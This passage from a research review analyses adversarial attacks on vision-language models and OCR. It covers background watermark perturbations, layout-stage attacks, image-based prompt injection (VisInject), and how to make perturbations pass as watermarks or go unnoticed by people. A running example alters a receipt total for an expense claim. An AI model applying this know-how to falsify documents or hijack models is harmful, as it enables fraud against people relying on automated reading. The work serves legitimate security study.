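|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text | 6.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Background | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | Text | 11.1% | 64.1% |
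| InternVL2.5 | Background | 3.5% | 21.6% |

Moving the strokes off the text did not weaken the attack on Qwen. If the attack worked by altering letters, it should have weakened when the strokes covered a twentieth as much ink. On InternVL, the same change cut the success rate by two-thirds, so placing the strokes on or near the text does help there. Even so, the background watermark fooled InternVL about six times as often as random noise in the same place.

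The background version still touched some letters, so before asking the models any questions, Han and colleagues picked out the 182 pages on which at least 80% of the strokes lay outside all content and the strokes covered at most 5% of the dark pixels in text blocks. On these pages, WASP succeeded on 99.0% of questions with Qwen and 19.5% with InternVL, compared with 1.3% and 3.0% for random noise. A few altered letters could still matter on some pages, but they are unlikely to explain a 99% success rate.

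A stroke on blank paper a few pixels from a word can still share a visual token with some of its letters, because each token in these models covers 28 by 28 pixels of the image that the model receives. To rule this out, an experiment would have to keep the strokes at least a full token away from all text. The corner patch on the invoices comes closer to this condition, because it is small enough to leave most of the page untouched.

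The number of tokens the strokes touch seems to matter on InternVL. As the stroke area grew from 2% to 10% of the page, the share of tokens touched rose from 18% to 70%, and the success rate rose from 23% to 78%. But smaller lettering with the same total area touched more tokens and worked slightly less well, so the number of tokens isn't the only factor.

### Attention and resizing

A pixel far from the text can affect the answer only if some step in the model combines information from both places. Attention does this directly. Suppose the patch with the 8 in 48.10 gives 70% of its attention weight to patches of the total and 30% to blank paper. An attacker who changes the paper can change its key vectors, and so its scores. If every blank patch's score rises by 2, its weight before normalisation grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The share that goes to the total then becomes

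0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 7.4) ≈ 0.24

The digits are unchanged, but the patch now takes in three times as much information from the paper as from the total. The attacker can also change the information itself by altering the paper's value vectors.

How far this mixing extends depends on the encoder. Qwen2.5-VL places the whole page on one grid, but Zhao and colleagues note that it uses window attention to reduce computation, so not all patches exchange information with each other in every layer. Han and colleagues suggest that interactions across the grid let background strokes alter the representation of text elsewhere. InternVL2.5 encodes each tile separately, so a stroke in one tile can't affect the encoding of text in another. This difference fits the placement results, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Han and colleagues say their experiments don't isolate the cause.

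An attack could also work through attention in the language model, which processes the visual tokens from all tiles together. Even if the text tokens were intact, thousands of damaged background tokens could draw attention away from them while the model writes its answer. Replacing the attacked text tokens with clean ones before they enter the language model would show which mechanism matters more. If that corrected the answers, the damage happened in the encoder.

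Attention maps give some evidence that marks scattered over a page disturb attention widely. Xu and colleagues mapped how attention weights in the document model mPLUG-DocOwl2 changed when they added ordinary watermarks. A mark in the centre or in one corner changed the weights mostly in the matching part of the sequence, while five scattered marks changed them throughout. Scattered marks also caused the largest loss of accuracy in 11 of 16 combinations of model and document type. The maps do not establish that the changes in attention caused the wrong answers.

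Resizing also mixes pixels, but only over short distances, so noise beside a letter can end up in the same pixel as the letter's edge. Shrinking the image more mixes pixels from farther apart. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on InternVL2.5, describes a thumbnail of the whole page that the model can receive along with the tiles. The thumbnail is 448 pixels wide and high, and the model represents it as a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. On a page 2,000 pixels high, each token covers a strip 125 pixels high, enough for several lines of text. A background stroke can therefore share a thumbnail token with text that it doesn't touch. The same text also appears much larger in a local tile, which may be one reason InternVL resists background strokes better than Qwen.

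Pix2Struct's preprocessing subtracts the page's average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, so a change in the corner alters the input values for the entire page. But the corner patch can shift the average by at most 1.5 levels, while black ink and white paper differ by about 240, and it shifts all pixels in the same direction. Such a small, uniform shift can't explain how an attacker obtains one chosen answer.

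### Losing text by losing the layout

A document program can also fail to transcribe text that it is able to read. MinerU2.5 (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works in two stages. It first shrinks the page to 1,036 by 1,036 pixels and locates each paragraph, table and formula, then crops these regions from the full-size page and reads each one with a prompt for that type of content. If the first stage misses a paragraph, the second never reads it, and if the first stage labels a paragraph as a formula, the second reads it with the wrong prompt.

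Han and colleagues used WASP to attack the layout stage and ran the full program on 1,651 pages. They measured the edit distance between the transcription and the correct text, scaled so that 0 is a perfect copy and values near 1 mean almost nothing matches. The distance was 0.064 with a plain watermark and 0.839 with WASP. The program may have misread the characters or read the wrong parts of the page.

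To find out, they took 200 pages and swapped parts of the process between the clean and attacked versions. In one test, the program used the layout and routing from the clean page but read the pixels of the attacked page. In another, it used the attacked page's layout and routing but read clean pixels:

| Layout and routing from | Pixels read in the second stage | Text edit distance |
|---|---|---|
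| Clean page | Clean | 0.062 |
| Clean page | Attacked | 0.072 |
| Attacked page | Clean | 0.843 |
| Attacked page | Attacked | 0.847 |

Nearly all the damage came from the layout and routing. Given the correct regions, the program read the attacked pixels almost as well as clean ones, even though the watermark ran across the text, but clean text didn't help when the regions were wrong. The layout stage found no content on 37 of the 200 attacked pages, and its average coverage of a page's content fell from 90% to 41%.

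The swap shows that a transcription can go badly wrong while the program can still read every word. It doesn't show that the reading stage is robust, since the attacker never optimised against it.

Small visible marks can cause layout errors without optimised noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, added marks covering about 0.1% of the page and tested an older MinerU pipeline and its rival PP-StructureV3. When the marks were placed to interfere with the layout, the share of questions that a language model answered correctly from the transcription fell by 7.3 percentage points for MinerU and 5.5 for PP-StructureV3. Erasing an equal area reduced it by only 0.4 and 0.5 points. Many of the lost blocks had less than 30% of their area covered. The marks could cross lines of text, so the test doesn't isolate changes to the background. It does confirm that where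 a change falls can matter more than how many pixels it covers. A smaller test on PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a recent VLM for documents, found the same kind of structural damage but no clear effect on the answers.

### What white-box attacks can settle

Attacks can cause wrong answers about text without editing the text's pixels, at least on Qwen2.5-VL and Pix2Struct. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an attack must edit those pixels. The background watermarks on Qwen2.5-VL come very close to being one, and the corner patch on Pix2Struct is another strong case. White-box access suits this question because the attacker can search directly for a perturbation that works. Finding one outside the text proves that it exists, even if the attacker's knowledge of the model is unrealistic.

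A failed search would prove much less. The corner patch succeeded against Donut on fewer than 20% of invoices, but a longer search, a better loss or a larger patch might do better. The claim is closer to the truth for a conventional recogniser, which receives only a strip of the page.

Attacks don't have to target the text region, but doing so can still help. On InternVL2.5, strokes placed on the text worked three times as well as strokes on the background, and in *Omni-Attack* the attack was usable only when confined to the text.

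It would be wrong to conclude from the success rates that background attacks are stronger than text-region attacks. The studies differ in almost everything that affects the rate:

| Attack | Attacker's access | Goal | Largest change per pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, background strokes | Gradients of the vision encoder and connector | Any wrong answer | About 127, on top of the watermark | 99% on Qwen2.5-VL, 22% on InternVL2.5 |
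| Pintore and colleagues, corner patch | Gradients of the whole model, and the question | One chosen answer | 96 | Almost 100% on Pix2Struct, below 20% on Donut |
| *Omni-Attack*, text region | Surrogates only | One chosen answer | 16 | 38.5% on GPT-4o |
| Sun and colleagues, whole page | Returned text only | A transcription almost unlike the original | 8 | None of nine pages on DeepSeek-OCR |

The 38.5% for *Omni-Attack* may well be harder to achieve than WASP's 99%. When the correct total is 48.10, WASP's figure would count an answer of 18.10, 1.99 or nothing at all as a success. The *Omni-Attack* figure counts only the attacker's chosen answer, from a closed model that the attacker never optimised against, with an eighth of the change per pixel.

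Han and colleagues' own transfer tests show how much of WASP's success depends on access. They took 200 pages that they had optimised against one model and gave them unchanged to another:

| Optimised against | Tested on | Plain watermark | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL2.5-2B | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% |
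| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% |

When transferred between the two model families, the optimised watermark was only 3 to 6 percentage points more effective than a plain one. The watermark in these tests covered text and paper evenly, so the results don't show how well strokes on the background alone would transfer. An attacker without access to the model might still need to change the text itself.

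## Whether confining a perturbation makes it harder to see

Noise over the whole receipt photograph changes 12 million pixels, while noise confined to the total and a small margin changes 4,608. The smaller change may not be harder to see, because the total is the part of the receipt that people look at, and an attacker who changes fewer pixels may have to change each of them by more.

### Four meanings of "inconspicuous"

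A perturbation can be small in amplitude, meaning that no pixel changes by much, or small in area, meaning that few pixels change. Brightening every pixel of the photograph by one level is small in amplitude, although it changes the whole image. A black dot in the margin is small in area, although it differs from the white paper by about 240 levels. Anyone can calculate both measures from the original and altered image files.

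Two other properties of a perturbation depend on the viewer. It goes undetected if the viewer doesn't notice it, which depends on the screen, the zoom, how long they look and whether they expect a change. It passes as normal if the viewer notices it but takes it for something innocent, such as a stamp or a poor scan. The word DRAFT across an invoice is large in both amplitude and area and easy to see, but few people would suspect an attack.

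Researchers have confused these with reading the text correctly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes tests in which 349 people identified handwritten digits, many of them altered. One group of 203 people identified 95% of the samples correctly. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) points out that the original research took such answers as proof that people could not perceive the changes. In its own experiment, 200 people tried to guess the machine's wrong answers for altered digits. Of these, 89% did better than chance, so they must have seen something of the change. The alterations in the 2015 work could push a pixel to full intensity, so this result may not hold for changes of 16 levels.

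Recent papers often infer that a perturbation is invisible from its amplitude alone. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) states that keeping the change within the budget "ensures the adversarial perturbations remain imperceptible". The "perceptual-stealth measurements" in *VisInject* (2026) are the budget and a similarity score, neither of which comes from testing viewers.

### What similarity scores measure

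The similarity score in *VisInject* is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the average squared change with the largest possible change:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared changes over all pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller average change. If every value changes by 16 levels, the MSE is 256 and the PSNR is about 24 dB. If only 2% of the pixels change by 16 levels, the MSE falls to 5.12 and the PSNR rises to about 41 dB. But inside the altered 2%, the MSE is still 256 and the PSNR about 24 dB, so a viewer who looks there sees noise as strong as if the whole image had been altered.

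The whole-image PSNR therefore depends on how much unchanged image surrounds the perturbation. Changing the box and margin around the receipt's total by 16 levels gives a PSNR of about 58 dB. Cropping the photograph to the receipt would lower the PSNR without changing any pixel of the total. In their work on the OCR program Calamari, Chen and colleagues replaced one word in Arial without a mask. The average PSNR was 26.9 dB for images of single words and 36.1 dB for images of sentences. They note that the number of affected pixels stayed the same.

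Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows and averages the results. In each window,

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ( (μ² + μ′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂) )

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the pixel values in the original window, μ′ and v′ are the mean and variance in the altered window, and c is the covariance between the two sets of pixel values. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for values from 0 to 255, prevent division by zero. Identical windows have a score of 1.

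Suppose an attacker adds noise of ±16 levels that is unrelated to the image and leaves the mean unchanged. The variance rises by 256 and the covariance stays at v, so the score becomes

SSIM ≈ (2v + 58.5) / (2v + 314.5)

On flat grey paper, v is 0 and the score is 0.19. In a window half covered by ink that is 200 levels darker than the paper, v is 10,000 and the score is 0.99. So SSIM penalises noise on blank paper far more than noise on text. The average over the whole image can still be high. If 2% of the windows score 0.19 and the rest are untouched, the image scores 0.98.

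*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) shows the effect of averaging. It compares its own attack, which perturbs the image's pixels, with ATPI, which writes an instruction on the image and adjusts the colour, size and position of the words to make them easier to read. ATPI had SSIM scores of 0.98 to 0.99, while the pixel perturbation scored 0.71 to 0.73. Across three datasets and five similarity measures, ATPI scored better in 14 of 15 comparisons. These scores don't show which change people would see, because a sentence written across a photograph is no less noticeable than faint noise.

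High similarity scores also can't replace testing with viewers when noise is spread over the whole image. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, report an SSIM of 0.990 and a PSNR of 28.2 dB for such noise at a budget of 16/255, and call the images visually indistinguishable based on these scores.

Similarity scores match people's ratings closely in some conditions. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Subjective Quality Assessment of Screen Content Images*, asked 96 people to rate 980 distorted images that combined text and pictures, such as web pages and slides. They applied seven kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and compression, at seven strengths. For random noise, PSNR and SSIM each had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. Across all seven kinds, the correlation fell to 0.62 for PSNR and 0.80 for SSIM. The scores rank different strengths of one distortion well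 but are less reliable for comparing different kinds. The study did not include noise confined to one word, which differs from noise over a whole page in kind as well as strength.

### Fewer pixels, larger changes

A fair comparison of visibility has to hold the effect on the model constant. In a linear model, the loss falls by the budget times the total gradient magnitude, ε Σ|gᵢ|. If the text region holds a share s of the whole image's total, a perturbation confined to the region needs a budget of

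ε_text = ε_whole / s

to lower the loss by the same amount. With a share of 60%, the budget must be about 1.67 times as large, or 27 levels instead of 16. The figures below assume that the text region covers 2% of the image, that every permitted value changes by the full budget, and that no value reaches 0 or 255:

| Pixels that change | Share of gradient | Budget needed | PSNR inside the region | PSNR over the image |
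|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 16 | 24.0 dB | 24.0 dB |
| Text region | 60% | 27 | 19.6 dB | 36.6 dB |
| Text region | 30% | 53 | 13.6 dB | 30.6 dB |
| Text region | 14% | 114 | 7.0 dB | 24.0 dB |

In every row for the text region, the attack changes the letters more than the whole-image attack does, yet the image's score is equal or better. In the last row, the confined perturbation changes pixel values by nearly half the available range and still matches the score for faint noise across the whole image.

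In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the choice of region strongly affected both the size of the change and the attack's success rate. They normally placed the altered area over the letter they wanted to change, and the attack always succeeded. When they moved the area about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer overlapped the letter, the mean squared change rose about eighteenfold. The success rate fell to 83% in the thin font Courier and to between 36% and 45% in the other four fonts.

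The linear model describes an attacker who has the target model's gradients and changes the image only slightly. It doesn't describe *Omni-Attack*, where changes to the text region worked far better on GPT-4o than changes to the whole image at the same 16/255 budget. An attacker who works through surrogates may therefore need a smaller budget for the text region than for the whole image, if a whole-image attack can reach the same success rate at all.

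### Noise on letters and on blank paper

The same noise can be easy to see in one part of an image and invisible in another. Vision scientists call it masking when a pattern in the image makes an added pattern harder to detect. *Visual masking in natural scenes* reports an experiment in which people had to pick which of three alternatives contained added noise. The noise was in 85-pixel-wide patches from 30 natural images. The contrast people needed to detect it varied with the patch's complexity, sharpness, brightness and fineness of texture. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports a similar experiment with distortion in the colour channels, in which detection thresholds correlated with the image's variance, entropy and edge density.

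This evidence favours confinement on a printed page. Text has many edges close together, while blank paper has almost none, so noise in the margins should be easier to see than equal noise between the strokes of a word. When Chen and colleagues' unmasked attack changed pixels by equal amounts, noise spread over the white background, and the average SSIM for words in Arial was 0.66. When they let the attack make large changes to influential pixels and small ones elsewhere, the SSIM was 0.97. An attacker can therefore keep much of the paper clean without a mask by limiting the total squared change instead of the largest change to any one pixel.

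Edges don't always hide noise, though. *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* sets separate visibility thresholds for edges, texture and smooth areas. Its reasoning is that even untrained viewers notice distortion more easily at clear edges, because these draw attention and have simple, familiar shapes. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* also finds that sensitivity to a local distortion depends on the structure around it. People detected subtler distortions in images of scenes than in images that resembled texture. Large, crisp digits have clear outlines, like objects in a scene, while a distant block of small print looks more like texture, so noise around a headline may be easier to see than the same noise in a footnote.

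People also tend to look at text. *The attraction of visual attention to texts in real-world scenes* (Wang and Pomplun, 2012) analysed the eye movements of 15 people who looked freely at photographs for three seconds each. The study compared 240 pieces of text with other objects of similar size, contrast and distance from the centre, and with areas of identical size and shape elsewhere in the same photographs. Viewers looked directly at a given piece of text with probability 0.18, compared with 0.08 for another object and 0.03 for a comparison area. An attacker who moves all the noise into the text region therefore puts it where people are more likely to look.

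The advantage for text shrank as the number of pieces of text in a photograph increased. The probability was 0.25 in photographs with one to four pieces of text and 0.09 in those with more than eight. On a crowded receipt, a casual viewer may never look at a given line. But a person processing expenses will look for the total, so these figures probably understate how much attention that person would give it.

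People may look at an area without noticing noise in it. Yang and colleagues also collected separate ratings for the text and the pictures in each image. Ratings of the whole image had a correlation of 0.93 with the text ratings and 0.88 with the picture ratings, but for random noise both correlations were about 0.98. If text made noise more objectionable, the text ratings should have predicted the overall ratings better for random noise too. The noise covered both text and pictures, so these results don't show how people would react to noise around text alone.

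The experiments behind these findings tested people, but none used adversarial perturbations. People could plausibly miss noise among letters because of masking, or see it because they pay attention to text. Whether they see it will depend on the size of the print, the strength of the noise and why they are looking at the page.

### Noise disguised as a watermark

Attackers can make a visible change look ordinary. FAWA, which Chen and colleagues built in 2020, disguises the change as a watermark. To choose where to put the watermark, the attacker first runs an attack without a mask and finds where the changes concentrate. In the experiments, the watermark was the word "ecml" in large letters at a 15-degree angle. Its grey value was about 174 out of 255, and the noise inside it could change each pixel's value by up to 51 levels.

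FAWA replaced letters and whole words with the attacker's choice in every case, and so did the same attack without a watermark. That makes the comparison more useful than one at equal budgets. For whole-word replacement in images of single Arial words, the results were:

| Attack | Mean squared change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no watermark | 133.9 | 26.9 dB | 0.888 |
| Noise inside the watermark | 44.6 | 31.6 dB | 0.982 |

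These scores evidently leave out the watermark itself, so Chen and colleagues must have measured the noise against the already watermarked image. Grey at 174 differs from white by 81 levels, so a watermark covering only 1% of a white image would add about 66 to the mean squared change, more than the 44.6 in the table. Measured against a clean white image, a watermark over 20% of the area would lower the PSNR to about 17 dB before the attacker added any noise.

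Even without optimised noise, the watermark also reduced Calamari's accuracy from 100% to 6.6% on Courier and to between 53% and 77% on the other fonts. Chen and colleagues explain that a grey background lowers the contrast of the letters, so the attacker needs less noise to change them. The smaller noise in the table is therefore not evidence that confinement by itself makes an attack more efficient.

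FAWA can also use coloured watermarks, because OCR programs usually convert an image to grey before reading it:

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The attacker can match a grey of 174 by setting red to 255, green to 166 and blue to 0. This produces a bright orange mark that stands out on white paper but leaves black letters easier to read than a grey mark does. Many people might accept this change even though they would notice it.

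No one has tested whether people do accept such watermarks. Chen and colleagues write that readers are so used to watermarks that they ignore them, but they ran no experiment with people. The volunteers who rated WASP's watermarks could usually read both the text and the mark, but they didn't judge whether the mark looked suspicious. The answer surely depends on the document, since "Confidential" across a contract is routine but a watermark on a restaurant receipt would be strange.

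### Strong patches or noise everywhere

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that perturbing a smaller area makes an attack less visible. Its method, HardPatch, needs only the text that a model returns. It divides a photograph into 49 equal patches and blanks each one in turn to see how much the model's answer changes. It then fills up to four of the most influential patches, at most about 8% of the image, with optimised noise.

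The HardPatch paper accepts that a patch may be noticeable up close, but argues that visibility depends on extent as well as strength, and that noise over the whole image leaves artefacts everywhere. It adds that a whole-image attack needs stronger noise to work when the attacker sees only the model's text output. In the paper's tests, whole-image noise at 16/255 took about twice as many queries as HardPatch and did worse. It did about as well only at 64/255, where the noise was obvious.

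At full budget, the whole-image noise (64/255) has a PSNR of 12 dB, while the patch attack (16/255) has a PSNR of 24 dB within the patches and 35 dB over the whole image. The patches are therefore weaker in amplitude as well as smaller in area, which reverses the trade-off in the linear model. This makes sense for an attacker without gradients, who can search a small area more efficiently.

Some details of the study weaken this comparison. The algorithm replaces a patch's contents with noise, which can change a pixel by far more than 16 levels, and Ai and colleagues don't explain how this fits the stated budget. They also report about 150 queries per attack, which is hard to reconcile with their settings, since every optimisation step tries 200 patterns and each pattern needs its own query.

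The claim that the patches are less perceptible rests on this reasoning and on example pictures. The study reports no human ratings or similarity scores, and its photographs and tasks don't test text recognition. On the receipt, one patch would be 571 by 429 pixels, many times larger than the total, 48.10. If the method replaced that patch with noise, people couldn't read the total either, so the change would fail the basic criterion for an attack on text recognition.

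### How to test it with people

No study here shows whether people notice a text-region perturbation less often than a whole-image perturbation that has the same effect on the model. As a starting point, *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) compares how 35 people perceived the results of two attacks on the same 80 photographs. Both attacks were set to produce the chosen wrong label reliably and with high confidence. The paper also notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network.

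A version for documents would use an open VLM and a varied set of receipts, forms and signs. For each image, the experimenter would find the smallest perturbation budget at which altering only the text region makes the model return one chosen wrong value for, say, nine of ten slightly different JPEG copies. They would then do the same with a whole-image perturbation and the same target. The visibility comparison would have to exclude images on which either attack fails, but the experimenter should report how many were excluded. Otherwise, an attack could look inconspicuous because it failed on the difficult images.

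In a detection test, each viewer would see the original and one altered version side by side, in random order, and pick the altered one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people judged 50 images one at a time, with one clean image for every four altered ones, so someone who called every image altered would be right 80% of the time. Showing the images in pairs avoids this problem. About 350 independent judgements per type of perturbation would usually be enough to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%, but a real test would need more because repeated judgements by the same viewer aren't independent.

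Comparing the optimised pattern with random noise under the same mask and budget would show whether the pattern is easier to see than noise in general. Everyone also needs to view the image at the same size on screen. If a program shrinks the receipt photograph to a quarter of its width by averaging, each screen pixel combines 16 original pixels, and independent noise of 16 levels falls to about 4. A viewer who zooms in to check the total would see the noise at full strength.

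A separate group should do an ordinary task without warning, such as entering the total from each receipt into an expense form and deciding whether to approve it. The experimenter would ask only afterwards whether anything had looked odd and what they thought had caused it. If someone enters 48.10 and reports nothing odd, the perturbation went undetected. If they enter 48.10 but mention a grainy patch and blame the camera, they saw the perturbation and took it for an ordinary flaw. If they enter 43.10, the attacker may have changed what people read as well.

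## Whether only the intended words change

The other argument for confining a perturbation to the text region is that it makes the attack precise. An attacker who wants a program to read 43.10 instead of 48.10 usually needs it to read everything else correctly, because a wrong date or garbled name may prompt someone to check the receipt. But "precise" can mean that the changed pixels stay within the region, that the output contains the attacker's chosen string, or that the rest of the output is unchanged, and an attack can have any one of these properties without the other two.

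Suppose an expense program asks a VLM for four fields on the receipt, and four attacks all aim to change the total to 43.10:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Restaurant | Date | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Da Marco | 14 May | 4.37 | 48.10 |
| A | Box around the total | Da Marco | 11 May | 4.31 | 18.10 |
| B | Whole image | De Marzo | 14 Mar | 4.37 | 43.10 |
| C | Whole image | Da Marco | 14 May | 4.37 | 18.10 |
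| D | Box around the total | Da Marco | 14 May | 4.37 | 43.10 |

Attack A is confined, but it does not produce the chosen total, and it corrupts the date and the tax. Attack B produces the chosen total but corrupts the restaurant's name and the date. Attack C does not produce the chosen total but leaves the other three fields intact. Only attack D is confined, produces the chosen total, and leaves the other three fields intact.

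### Counting hits and side effects

If any wrong field counts as a success, all four attacks succeed. If the chosen total has to appear, the success rate is 50%, and if nothing else may change, it is 25%. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported two separate rates:

target hits = attacks that return the chosen string / all attacks

unintended changes = other fields that change / all other fields

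In the example, two of the four attacks (50%) hit the target. Attacks A and B each change two of the three other fields, while C and D change none, so the rate of unintended changes is 4 in 12, or 33%.

These two rates don't show how often an attack hits the target and changes nothing else. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks hit the target and 30 of the 300 other fields change. If all 30 changes are on receipts where the attack missed, 40 attacks changed only the total, but if they are on 30 different receipts where it hit, only 10 did. A study should therefore also report the share of attacks that hit the target and change nothing else.

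Researchers should count changes from the model's own reading of the unaltered image, because models misread some fields without any attack. Output can also vary between two readings of the same image. If 8% of the untargeted fields change under attack and 5% change between two readings of the unaltered image, the attack accounts for about 3 percentage points.

### From confined pixels to confined errors

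The argument that a text-region perturbation affects only the text in that region has three premises:

1. The attack changes no pixels outside the region.
2. The model's representation of every other word depends only on that word's own pixels.
3. The model writes every other word from that representation alone.

If all three conditions hold, the other words can't change. An OCR program that crops each line and reads it separately nearly meets the conditions for text on other lines, but a VLM does not.

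Premise 2 conflicts with attention, which combines information from different patches. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) averaged the attention maps of BLIP-2's image encoder over 1,000 photographs. Before layer 24, patches attended mainly to themselves and their neighbours. In later layers, attention spread across the image. A local change can still spread widely before layer 24, because each layer passes on what earlier layers have already mixed. The encoder divides its 224-pixel images into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so information that moves just one patch per layer can cross the grid in 15 layers.

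Premise 3 conflicts with word-by-word generation, in which one wrong word can lead to others. A model that writes the false total 43.10 might then give the tax as 3.92 to match. Errors that spread this way can only affect later words, whereas a disturbance in the encoder can affect words on either side. An experimenter could therefore compare the errors before and after the altered word in a transcription, since extra errors before it could not have spread through generation.

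The conclusion could still be roughly true even though two of the premises are false. The model writes the highest-scoring token, so a small disturbance often doesn't change the output. If "14" leads "11" by 5 points in the date and the perturbation reduces this lead by 0.3, the model still writes "14". Unintended changes may therefore be limited to faint words, where the model's first and second choices have similar scores.

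In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon provide some evidence on how far errors spread. They tested 15 systems on 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. Before rendering each document as an image, they altered about 5% of its characters by scrambling the inner letters of words, replacing letters at random, or swapping in letters that look similar. The altered characters were fully legible, so a correct transcription would reproduce the alterations.

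Errors also rose on unaltered English words. When other words on the page had scrambled letters, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words was 7.3 times its rate on the original pages, and Qwen3.5-4B's was 6.3 times. For the conventional programs Tesseract and docTR, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2.7. In absolute terms, the increase for Qwen3-VL-4B was small. Its word error rate over the whole page rose by only 3.3 percentage points, and about 93% of the words were unaltered, so the error rate on those words can have risen by roughly 3.6 points at most. The model still read nearly all of them correctly, even though each page had about 44 scrambled words, far more than the single number that an attack on a receipt might alter.

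### Literal reading and correction

Language expectations can also change the outcome at the altered word itself. Shown the typo "prbolem", a VLM may write "problem", because it expects the real word. To measure this, Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on altered words by type and counted how often the wrong output was the original word. The results for scrambled English words include:

| System | Type | Errors that restored the original word | Rise in word error rate, whole page |
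|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document VLM | 58.6% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 27.4% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General VLM | 1.7% | 1.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0% | 0.1 points |
| Tesseract | Conventional OCR | 0% | 0.2 points |

The middle column gives shares of errors, not of all altered words. olmOCR left 59% of the scrambled words uncorrected. Qwen3-VL-4B, which Lee and colleagues studied more closely, corrected up to about 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with more than seven.

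Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between types of system to how strongly each relies on its knowledge of language. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a general-purpose model with plenty of such knowledge, yet it copied the altered text about as faithfully as Tesseract did. VLMs therefore often correct altered text, but not always.

An earlier version of the work, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, compared seven models on 1,706 documents. Models restored the original word far more often when the altered word still resembled it. On scientific papers, Qwen3-VL-235B restored the original in 80% of its errors on look-alike substitutions, 69% on scrambled words and under 1% on random letters. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B did so in 64%, 54% and under 1%, so the larger model was not more literal. GLM-OCR, a document model, restored the original in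 66% of its errors on look-alike substitutions, but it made few errors, and its word-level F1 score fell by only 1.6 points.

Models can also correct text inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) describes a Qwen model that corrected the misspelling "avejas" in historical Uruguayan documents but kept "permamentes". The conventional program docTR seemed to copy the spelling as written, though it made other recognition errors.

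Suppose that a model adds a score for how well a word fits the image to a score for how likely the word is in ordinary language. One attack tries to change "paid" to "pald", and another tries to change the surname "Marten" to "Marlen":

| Candidate | Image score, before → after | Language score | Total, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 5 → 2 | 4 | 9 → 6 |
| pald | 0 → 4 | 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Marten | 5 → 2 | 0 | 5 → 2 |
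| Marlen | 0 → 3 | 0 | 0 → 3 |
| Martin | 1 → 1 | 3 | 4 → 4 |

Both attacks succeed when judged by the image alone. But the model still writes "paid" after the first attack, because its knowledge of language corrects the error. After the second, it writes "Martin", a name that is neither on the page nor the one the attacker chose. Because the name is plausible, this error is harder to notice than a misspelling.

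*LinguDistill* (2026) reports similar errors that occurred without any attack. It describes a model retrained to recover language ability that it had lost when it learned to process images. The retrained model read "PEAEC" as "peace" and a handwritten "soul" as "saul". It failed on 11 of 50 meaningless strings, compared with 4 before the retraining. It also sometimes answered with real text from the wrong part of a document, which on a receipt could mean giving the tax as the total.

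Neither Amazon study used optimised noise, so their rates don't predict how often correction would undo an attack. Lee and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-VL-4B suggests when it might. The model restored the original word only when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. When the two differed enough, it copied the altered letters. On ordinary words, a weak perturbation might therefore fail where a stronger one works, but correction does little to protect amounts.

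### Disruption without the chosen words

An attack can change almost every answer but rarely produce the words the attacker wanted. *VisInject* scores these two outcomes separately. The attacker first optimises an image so that two to four open models reply to ordinary questions with a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". A pretrained network then turns this image into noise of at most 16/255, which the attacker adds to a different picture.

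The experiment combined seven phrases, three groups of surrogates and seven pictures, four of them screenshots or documents. Four open models answered 15 questions about the pictures, which gave 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked answers:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer changed, by text similarity | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially, according to a language model | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
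| Chosen phrase, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Measured by text similarity, the attack changed about 88 answers for every one that contained any trace of the phrase. By the language model's stricter criterion, it changed about 62. BLIP-2's answers did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs. The other three models gave a different answer nearly every time, though the similarity measure also counts harmless rewording as a change.

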